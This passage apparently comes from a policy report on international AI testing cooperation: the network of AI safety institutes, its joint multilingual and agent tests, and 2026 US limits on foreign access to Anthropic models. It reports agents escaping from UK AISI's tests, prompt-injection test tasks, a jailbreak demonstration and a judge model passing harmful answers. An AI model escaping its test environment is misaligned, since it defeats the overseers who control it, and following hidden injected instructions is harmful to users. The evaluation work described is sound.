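The alliance's influence is harder to assess because there is no comparable test without an ally. It clearly didn't determine the details, since the United States had many allies and worked this closely with only one. It may have mattered most by making the arrangement politically acceptable. In 2024, an American company could show an unreleased model to a British institute with the approval of the US government, which had announced the partnership and promised joint feedback. Offering the model to a Chinese institute,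 however skilled, would have been a much greater political risk.

The alliance probably became more important as testing moved towards national security. Britain and the United States already exchange secret intelligence, so they have security clearances and protected channels that most partners lack. But secrecy gives each government more reasons to keep findings to itself, and CAISI's agreements are meant partly to inform Washington about international competition in AI, which can include competition from allies.

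Either institute can therefore lose access to a developer's models even if the alliance holds and the institute keeps its skills. This happened to UK AISI in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld a new model. The institutes can test open-weight models such as Kimi K3 without an agreement with the developer.

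## The international network of AI safety institutes

Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members presented three joint tests of AI models between November 2024 and July 2025. They exchanged test questions, translations and results, but there is no sign that any of them showed the others an unreleased model. The Network's members have to trust each other with much less than the partners in the far smaller British-American arrangement do.

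### From eleven signatories to ten members

The Network grew out of an AI summit in Seoul, where the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a statement on 21 May 2024. The UK government published it as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which announces a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" but does not define a key partner. The signatories based their cooperation on openness, transparency and reciprocity, and listed possible joint work, such as writing evaluations and sharing information about models "as appropriate". The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points out that the statement built on existing bilateral agreements between some of the signatories.

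The list had changed by the time the Network first met, in San Francisco that November:

| | Signed in Seoul | Own seat in the Network |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, Italy | Yes | No |
| Kenya | No | Yes |

Germany and Italy were initially potential members of the network. In September, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed that Kenya would instead be the final member for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. Germany and Italy now take part only through the EU's seat. France is also in the EU but has its own seat, so EU membership alone doesn't explain why Germany and Italy have none.

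Countries without an AI safety institute could join the Network because it also admitted "government mandated offices" that deal with AI safety. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) counts only five countries that had set up an institute by August 2024: Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada. The EU's AI Office did similar work.

Kenya's admission is the hardest to explain by any single rule. It had not signed the statement and had no company building frontier models. It may have been admitted because the United States had named it a major non-NATO ally in June 2024, or because it gave the Network its only African member. Membership seems to depend more on American partnership than on formal entry criteria. Most of the other members are formal military allies of the United States, and Singapore is a close security partner. Silicon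 UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted that China was left out, although it had attended the Bletchley Park summit in 2023.

### A mission statement without an entry test

In its launch mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as technical organisations and sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Under inclusion, the members promise to share information and tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development, and they stress cultural and linguistic diversity. But they don't offer those countries seats or say how a government could get one. The statement also sets no political conditions, such as democracy.

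Just before the launch, Adan and colleagues observed that the Network had no formal procedures for deciding who was eligible for membership or for making any other decisions. They thought it was better described as a gathering than as an organisation. The mission statement did not set out any such procedures, and in July 2026 the Network still had the same ten members.

This makes the Network different from the OECD's chemicals system, where India could read the laboratory rules before it applied. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 and hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, where the Network's members planned to meet, but it still has no seat in the Network. India may never have asked for one. If it did ask and the members refused, it would have no published standard to compare itself with, and could not tell whether it lacked expertise, good security or the right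 allies.

### Three rounds of joint tests

| Presented at | Models | Tests | Members that ran them |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented facts, several languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| Paris, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore, with repeat runs by Japan and Australia |
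| Vancouver, July 2025 (fraud and leaks) | One closed and one open-weight model | 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| Vancouver, July 2025 (hacking) | Two open-weight models | 119 hacking challenges | Britain, the EU, Australia |

The Llama test was a small pilot, and the members had its results ready for the launch (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*). It was the only one of the three tests with the United States listed as a participant. The other nine members all contributed to both later exercises, so the country with the most frontier developers missed the Network's largest tests. The United States did contribute some software, since the hacking tests used CAISI's version of a public set of challenges.

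**Harmful requests in ten languages.** *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in other languages, such as Telugu. They started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Members translated these into as many as nine other languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the prompts on both models. A third model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and human speakers of the language checked its verdicts and made the final decision.

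On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, though the results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. On privacy, however, the English answers were worse than those in the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

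The judging model was less reliable in some languages than in others. Its ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user had a named person's lock of hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The tested model's answer mentioned legal issues but explained what the test would need, and the judging model rated it acceptable.

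Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems, with the same settings, to see whether the computing environment affected the results. Singapore repeated the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and judged the runs consistent enough to use a single run for the analysis. The members still recommended several runs in every language next time.

Institutes that followed the same instructions and got the same computer output could still be testing different things if their laws differed. Canadian reviewers, who handled Cantonese, found a prompt meant to test whether the models would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so an answer that counted as a failure elsewhere could be acceptable there.

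The published description would also make the exercise harder to repeat. It lists both models at 20 to 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but the open version of Mistral Large released in 2024 has 123 billion. An outsider would first have to find out which model the institutes had used.

**Fraud and leaks by agents.** The July 2025 exercise moved from models that answer questions to agents that use tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, explain that Singapore gave the agents simulated tools, such as email and banking functions, and three kinds of task:

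- A user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file or website contains a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The agent passes if it does the job and ignores the instruction.
- A user asks for something harmless that could go wrong, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contains a password. The agent passes if it completes the task safely or asks for clarification.

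The larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller, open model averaged 23%. These rates are far lower than those in the language exercise, but they don't measure safety alone. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools, and roughly 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures.

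The smaller model scored about 8% better in Farsi than in English at avoiding leaks of sensitive information. The Canadian reviewers suspected that it was worse at following hidden instructions and operating tools in Farsi, and they expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. A government that saw only the score might have concluded that the model was safer in Farsi.

Reviewers also disagreed about what counted as harm. Some thought it acceptable for an agent to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and others did not. The two judging models' verdicts differed from those of humans on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language, and were particularly unreliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The humans' totals also differed in places. The larger model's English pass rate is 57.1% in the Canadian part of the report and 60% in the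 French part. The difference is about four or five tasks and could come from how each team treated cases that nobody could classify.

Britain led the hacking part of the exercise. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia first ran the same baseline to make sure their setups matched, and then each changed different settings. They used 40 professional-level challenges from the Cybench collection and 79 easier ones from InterCode, and gave the agents ten attempts at each challenge.

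In one set of baseline runs, the two models solved 67.5% and 56.5% of the InterCode challenges but only 10.5% and 8.2% of the Cybench challenges. The choice of challenges therefore affected the results much more than the choice of model. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process led to almost no extra successes. Changing the prompt or removing a tool also had no significant effect, partly because the agents found ways to work without the missing tool.

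Faults in the test environment could matter more. The instructions for one InterCode challenge gave the wrong name for a file, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another challenge, the file was online but the agent's virtual machine could not reach it, and both models failed every time. Signs of such faults appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A better agent might have worked around many of them, but the tests probably underestimated both models' capabilities.

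Repeated attempts also gave different results. One model solved 49% of the InterCode challenges on some attempts and failed them on others, and for the other model the figure was 57%. Suppose that a model solves a challenge on three out of ten attempts. If two institutes each try it once, the probability that one sees a success and the other a failure is

2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

They would disagree 42% of the time even if neither made a mistake. The institutes found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a partner can get most of the benefit of repetition from about five attempts.

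In the detailed analysis, the stronger model got worse when testers raised the "temperature", a setting that makes answers more random, while the weaker one hardly changed. The summary of key findings also mistakenly swaps the two models. A partner who followed the advice without reading the analysis would have been careful about temperature with the wrong model.

### What access the members gave one another

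The institutes could download Llama, Mistral Large, Gemma and both models in the hacking tests, so nobody had to entrust a secret model to anyone else. One model in the fraud tests was closed, and the report does not name it. Those tests needed only the model's answers and tool use, and nothing in the description suggests that the model was unreleased. On the levels described earlier, members shared methods and results and used either public weights or what appears to have been ordinary query access. Most of the test questions also came from public collections.

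There was so little to steal that the members hardly needed to worry about one another's intentions. If the gain from a joint test is 2 and the possible loss is 0.1, the threshold from the earlier formula is 0.1/2.1, or about 5%. But the members did depend on one another's competence, because a careless translation or mislabelled answer could spoil the comparison for everyone.

Adan and colleagues had advised the Network not to try to obtain unreleased models, even though this would let more institutes test them and would spare companies from dealing with each government separately. They warned that details of such models could help others copy dangerous abilities, and that some members had weaker computer security than Britain and the United States. Companies would also want to choose which members got access, particularly since the EU's AI Office can regulate them and most other members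 cannot. Finally, the Network cannot put pressure on companies, whereas the American and British governments have some influence over those based in their territory.

All of this fits what happened in late 2024, when the American and British institutes tested unreleased models by themselves and tested only a public model with the larger group.

### A new name and an American agenda

The members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They dropped "Safety Institutes" from the Network's name and adopted the current one. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a shift in focus towards the science of measurement, in response to members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

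Britain also became Network Coordinator. Until then, the Network had no secretariat, and the British and American governments had shared the work of organising meetings and passing on information. The role involves leading work on joint guidance, but it doesn't appear to give Britain any power over other members or over who can join.

Two months later, the members published a list of practices they agreed on. They said evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they begin, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. The members could not yet agree on how much to publish about dangerous abilities, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

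Very little in that list depends on a country's political values, but the American government described its own participation in strongly political terms. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI's aims in the Network include promoting practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and CAISI will continue to advocate for American interests there.

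Governments usually pursue their own interests in international bodies, and it may be better to admit it. But the American statement is hard to reconcile with the mission statement's promise to engage countries everywhere. A government outside the Network could reasonably suspect that admission depends on its relations with the United States, and without written criteria the members would struggle to prove otherwise. The other nine members have not adopted the American wording, and the technical guidance doesn't reflect it.

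In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside another research conference, and completed their first guidance document. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice for independent evaluators on how to choose tests, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep proper logs. The guidance builds on a NIST publication, so the United States has shaped the Network's methods even though it did not take part in the larger joint tests.

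Individual members also published papers on unsettled questions. The Canadian institute, writing about disclosure, argued for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding dangerous biological, chemical or hacking data and detailed findings about jailbreaks. France's institute suggested that evaluators with few resources start with light tests, as UK AISI had planned to do. The Network plans to write guidance on agents next, but none of this work amounts to mutual recognition.

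### Proposals for who should belong

Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed three tiers of membership:

- Core members would be countries with an established institute or an equivalent body. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything that the Network shares, so they would also need strong computer security.
- Associate members would be countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning. They would join working groups and see some of the shared material, but have no vote.
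- Observers could be other governments, international organisations, universities or companies. They would contribute to particular projects.

Associate status could also suit a country that does serious work but that core members don't trust enough for other reasons. Companies could only be observers, because the think tank worried that they might gain too much influence over the bodies that test their products.

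*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* approaches the question differently. It asks which group of countries should write safety standards, and it rates three possible groups on how quickly they could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept their work, and how much they know about AI:

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable work |
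|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, with or without the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Global membership | Low | High | Low | Common terms and technical compatibility |

The global group already exists as the joint committee on AI of ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards bodies. In August 2024 it had 39 participating countries and 26 observers. Its members typically revise a standard only every five years, which is very slow for AI.

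These ratings are the paper's own judgements, not measurements, and they apply to writing standards, which doesn't require anyone to hand over a model. Still, they suggest that a country's place could depend on the task, which the tier proposal partly misses. The same government might help define terms in a large committee but take no part in setting thresholds.

### A small circle or a wide one

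Secrecy is the best reason to keep the group small. If each member independently has a 3% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that none of n members leaks it is 0.97ⁿ, which is about 94% for two members, 74% for ten, and 30% for forty. In practice the risk would vary a lot between members, and one member with poor security could undo everyone else's precautions.

But this is an argument against sharing secrets with everyone, and the Network has shared hardly any so far. On these figures, it is already too large for testing unreleased models. When the tests cover public models and use mostly public questions, having forty members instead of ten would add almost no danger.

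Supporters of a small group also expect like-minded governments to work faster and agree more easily on how much risk to accept. That seems right for safety thresholds, which involve political choices as well as science, but it explains much less about the work the Network has done. Reviewers from friendly countries argued over a patient's data and a copyright prompt, and their shared political values did not settle the disagreements. Shared values also did not keep the United States in the larger exercises.

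Supporters of a wider network note that a dangerous model can do harm anywhere, including in countries that had no say in how it was tested. They also argue that countries are more likely to use standards they helped write. Adan and colleagues point out that some countries close to the frontier, including the United Arab Emirates, are outside the Network. A more practical reason is that a wider group can supply speakers of more languages. In the joint tests, Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and reviewed the Kiswahili answers, and Singapore supplied reviewers for Hindi. Without such speakers, the institutes would have had to rely on models to judge the answers, and those models made more mistakes in several of the less common languages.

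However, each new member adds work. Every additional language in the fraud exercise meant translating 156 tasks and 132 tools, and translation mistakes made some tools fail. New members may have few experts and little money, and a large group can agree only on what its most reluctant member will accept. Small working groups would reduce this problem, and joint funding could help poorer countries take part. Several neighbouring countries could also share a regional institute, which is roughly how Germany and Italy are represented now.

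On balance, the evidence supports having a wide group of countries work together on methods and public models, and a much smaller group handle anything that could do harm if it leaked. Setting out these two tiers would formalise a division that already exists in practice. It would also be fairer than the present arrangement, because a country could find out what it had to do to join the smaller group.

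However, someone would still have to decide which country belongs in which tier. It is harder to check whether a government's computers are secure enough than whether it has an institute, and existing members might be tempted to find fault with countries they dislike, as the great powers did when Japan sought recognition as an equal. Inspections like those in the Common Criteria system would make that more difficult, provided that founding members had to pass them too. Agents escaped from UK AISI's own tests in July 2026, which is a good reason not to exempt founding members.

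## The United States limits foreign access to American models, 2026

In 2026 the US government began to decide which foreigners could use the most capable American AI models. In June it barred all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, then lifted the ban 18 days later. In September it reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI, its closest partner in testing, until American officials had reviewed them. In October the press reported that it had withdrawn the request.

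Officials and companies have confirmed some of these events publicly. Others rest on what unnamed people told journalists:

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview for selected organisations | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds organisations in more than 15 countries | Anthropic; the names of the countries come from a press report |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic; an unnamed US official |
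| 26 June | It lets some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again | A letter from the commerce secretary; Anthropic |
| 30 June | It lifts the ban | The commerce secretary; Anthropic |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only | Anthropic |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request about UK AISI | Unnamed US and British officials |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed it | A newspaper report |
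| 12 October | Britain's AI minister confirms that UK AISI is testing the latest models | The minister's speech |

### The first recipients of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to repair their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received it. All eleven named partners are based in the United States, and none is a government.

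The British government was the first foreign government known to have examined the model. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters in April that UK AISI had tested it that month and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes her as saying that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. Britain was also negotiating access for its banks and other firms. Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026) claims that this would make Britain the only country outside the United States with such an arrangement, but Crowdfund Insider is a small trade publication and no official source confirms the claim.

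On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements before joining. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The company did not name the partners' countries. The Financial Times, as cited by the Australian magazine Information Age, listed France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

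This group doesn't match any of the groups that governments had formed. India and Switzerland are not members of the Network, and Switzerland is militarily neutral. Anthropic seems to have chosen partners mainly because their software was worth protecting, and then checked their security. But it consulted the US government before expanding the project, and it wrote in April that the United States and its allies had to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

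The White House published an executive order on advanced AI the same day. The order provides for the US government to preview certain models before any other "trusted partner", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI. Companies take part voluntarily. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, so a foreign government cannot tell whether a model it wants to test is one of them. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when officials may demand access to a model.

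### The directive of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that pass questions about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to another Anthropic model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and the company intended it for vetted security teams.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 "by any foreign national", inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends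 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The ban therefore covered a German engineer in California as well as a customer in Berlin. The wording Anthropic published makes no exception for allied governments, so UK AISI, which had tested both models before launch, presumably could not have continued.

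Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Requiring a login would not have been enough, because many companies build AI models into their own software, which may automatically send requests from staff in several countries. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

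The company complied but objected on several grounds:

- The government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.
- In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that people already knew about. Other public models could find them without a jailbreak.
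- Perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models.
- The government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the problem because it had recently filed to sell shares to the public. It acknowledged that narrow jailbreaks existed and claimed only that nobody had found a universal one, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, one peer said that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards before the launch, including some that could produce instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed the tests but did not respond to that claim, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*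 (2026).

But some independent experts agreed with the company's main point. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* describes an open letter from prominent security specialists. They accepted that such models could find flaws and write working attacks, but argued that other models could too and that the ban put defenders at a disadvantage.

The government said little in public about its reasons. The letter of 12 June gave no details of the concern, although RUSI quotes a reference to technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that researchers, supposedly at Amazon, had found the jailbreak and that, according to anonymous sources, officials may have feared a group linked to China would use it.

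The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. RUSI thinks Washington was making a public example of Anthropic. That may be part of the explanation, but officials were evidently worried about more than one company, because OpenAI also limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the US government after the administration asked it to.

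### How Anthropic regained access for its users

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relaxed the ban on 26 June. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes a letter in which he wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" in addressing the risks and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described these partners as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and DW reported that they were American firms.

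On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions. He wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models. It also promised government partners more access to its models before release and its own staff to support the tests, according to GovCon Wire. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reports.

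The agreement therefore strengthened the American government's position as first tester. The published terms did not give allies earlier access or even a warning before the next ban.

Delegates at a July meeting in Seoul wanted the US government to share relevant information earlier before imposing similar restrictions, according to Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's AI safety institute, also worried that tighter American and Chinese controls could change who had access to frontier AI worldwide. The McMahon Act had similarly cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets in 1946.

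### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It also said it was working with the US government to add more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. ITPro reports that this was the first time UK AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. Some British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied publicly that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and pointed out that UK AISI had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

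On 24 September Politico reported a possible explanation. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An unnamed senior American official told Politico the aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them. The official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

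The claim about a standing policy is hard to check. UK AISI had tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, so if a US-first rule existed, American officials either had finished with each model in time or did not enforce the rule. It is also uncertain whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that it did, while Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

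It is also unclear how firm the request was. Politico wrote that the White House "asked" the companies, whereas Bloomberg later referred to a policy that required White House approval. The difference may not have mattered much to Anthropic, because it knew after the June ban that the government could turn a request into an order, and American companies have to obey the country's export law.

UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter the institute published in September. According to The Indian Express's account of the letter, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. If so, the company was applying a rule about nationality rather than singling out the institute. The American official's explanation did not mention UK AISI's conduct either, though agents had escaped from its tests in July, which would have been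 an obvious reason for caution.

The official's stated reason fits Mythos 5.1 better than some other models, because keeping a model from allied testers protects American systems only while few other people have it. On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute.

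### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, allowing American developers to give UK AISI early access again. The Straits Times carried a Reuters account of that report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when its account was published.

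Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed in a speech the next day that UK AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models". The Telegraph attributed this to his lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon and did not say whether UK AISI now had Mythos 5.1. The September request reportedly concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Gemini example doesn't show that UK AISI had received the models in dispute.

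Anthropic had already begun to widen access to that model. On 6 October it included Mythos 5.1 in a programme that security professionals could apply to join, but it did not say in its brief notice whether foreigners would qualify.

When journalists asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on somebody else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was "very confident" Britain would be able to test the latest models. Neither government has published a text committing the United States to this, and the 2024 memorandum did not promise access to unreleased models either. Washington can therefore again withdraw the permission that Britain has regained.

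### Britain's partnership with Canada

On 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI safety that they had first announced in May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes three kinds of work:

- The two governments will develop compatible security standards, so that each can recognise the other's good practice.
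- They will share more information, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels" for sensitive reports.
- Their institutes will regularly exchange findings about models and methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have exchanged secret intelligence for decades. Britain and Canada can use Five Eyes channels to exchange a detailed account of a jailbreak without building a new system. Adan and colleagues suggested this approach for national-security tests. Using these channels also means that the two countries have not formed a sharing group without the United States, which belongs to the Five Eyes and is home to the developers whose models they most want to examine.

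The announcement calls the two countries "close allies" and mentions a meeting of "like-minded ministers" that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened on 18 September. Like-minded states see one another as sharing political values or interests. The British text does not name the governments that attended or explain what made them like-minded. The Seoul statement's reference to "key partners" is similarly unclear.

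Britain planned to work with Canada before the September request. Kendall had said in April that Britain would work with "middle powers" including France, Germany and Canada, and Solomon's meeting took place six days before Politico's report. Events in the summer and autumn made the plan more urgent.

The partnership between the UK and Canada can help both countries interpret test results, share the cost of testing and notice each other's mistakes. It can't give them access to an unreleased American model, and a developer's terms may stop UK AISI from sharing its findings with Canada.

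This approach is in some tension with Britain's wider ambitions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" in drawing up one set of global principles for frontier AI. He plans to make AI the main subject of Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Saudi Arabia. Governments outside the Five Eyes may doubt the neutrality of a country that shares its most sensitive findings with four allies, though they might still accept its technical advice.

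### The American institute in November

By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office (republished by Broadband Breakfast as *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it.

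The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

These problems matter to Britain because a US-first rule makes the timing of British tests depend on the American review. A small review team may take longer, and if it doesn't publish its findings, allies depend on it to share them privately.

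### Should the home state go first?

The argument for an American head start is strongest for models that are good at hacking. Such a model can find flaws in software that hospitals, banks and power companies use, and people need time to repair them. The first users of Mythos Preview, about 50 in all, found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic reported that checking and repairing them had become the main difficulty. Giving the model to more organisations while repairs are under way increases the risk of a leak. A government also has a particular duty to protect its own citizens, and it can investigate and punish a leak much more easily at home than abroad.

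The earlier formula shows how an ally can lose access without losing anybody's trust. Suppose that American officials think there is a 90% chance that UK AISI will keep faith, and that its tests are worth 2 to the United States. If a leak would cost 20 before defenders repair the flaws and 10 afterwards, sharing is worth, on average,

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2 before the repairs, and 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = +0.8 afterwards.

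With these invented figures, waiting makes sense. But tests lose much of their value once the developer has released the model. If the delay reduces their value from 2 to 0.5, the average result after the repairs is 0.45 − 1 = −0.55, and the United States has no reason to share. A head start is therefore useful only if it ends while the British testers can still influence the release.

This calculation also leaves out what Britain loses if it is excluded from testing. Criminals can use an American model to attack a British hospital, so the British government needs to know what to prepare for. After UK AISI tested the Mythos and Fable models, it worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators, as the minister told the House of Lords in June. Without access to the models, Britain could not have based that advice on its own evidence.

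The United States would also lose the kind of second opinion that proved useful when the two institutes tested o1. Much of the software at risk is the same in both countries, so American companies can repair flaws that British testers find early.

Several peers concluded from the June ban that Britain should build its own model. The government is already investing £1.6 billion in British AI companies and hardware, partly so that other countries will depend on Britain for something. That could give it more influence in Washington, much as its uranium did in 1948. But attackers will use whichever model works best, and UK AISI could not learn what an American model can do by testing a British one.

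A fixed time limit would deal with much of the disagreement. The American government could test a new model for a week or two, then let allied institutes test it before the developer released it. If UK AISI ran a light round of tests of about the same length, the two reviews would delay a release by two to four weeks. Developers would dislike the wait, and officials would want an exception for the most dangerous models, but Britain would at least know when to expect access. None of the published accounts of the October reversal make that timing clear.

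## The United States and China: what rivals can test or share

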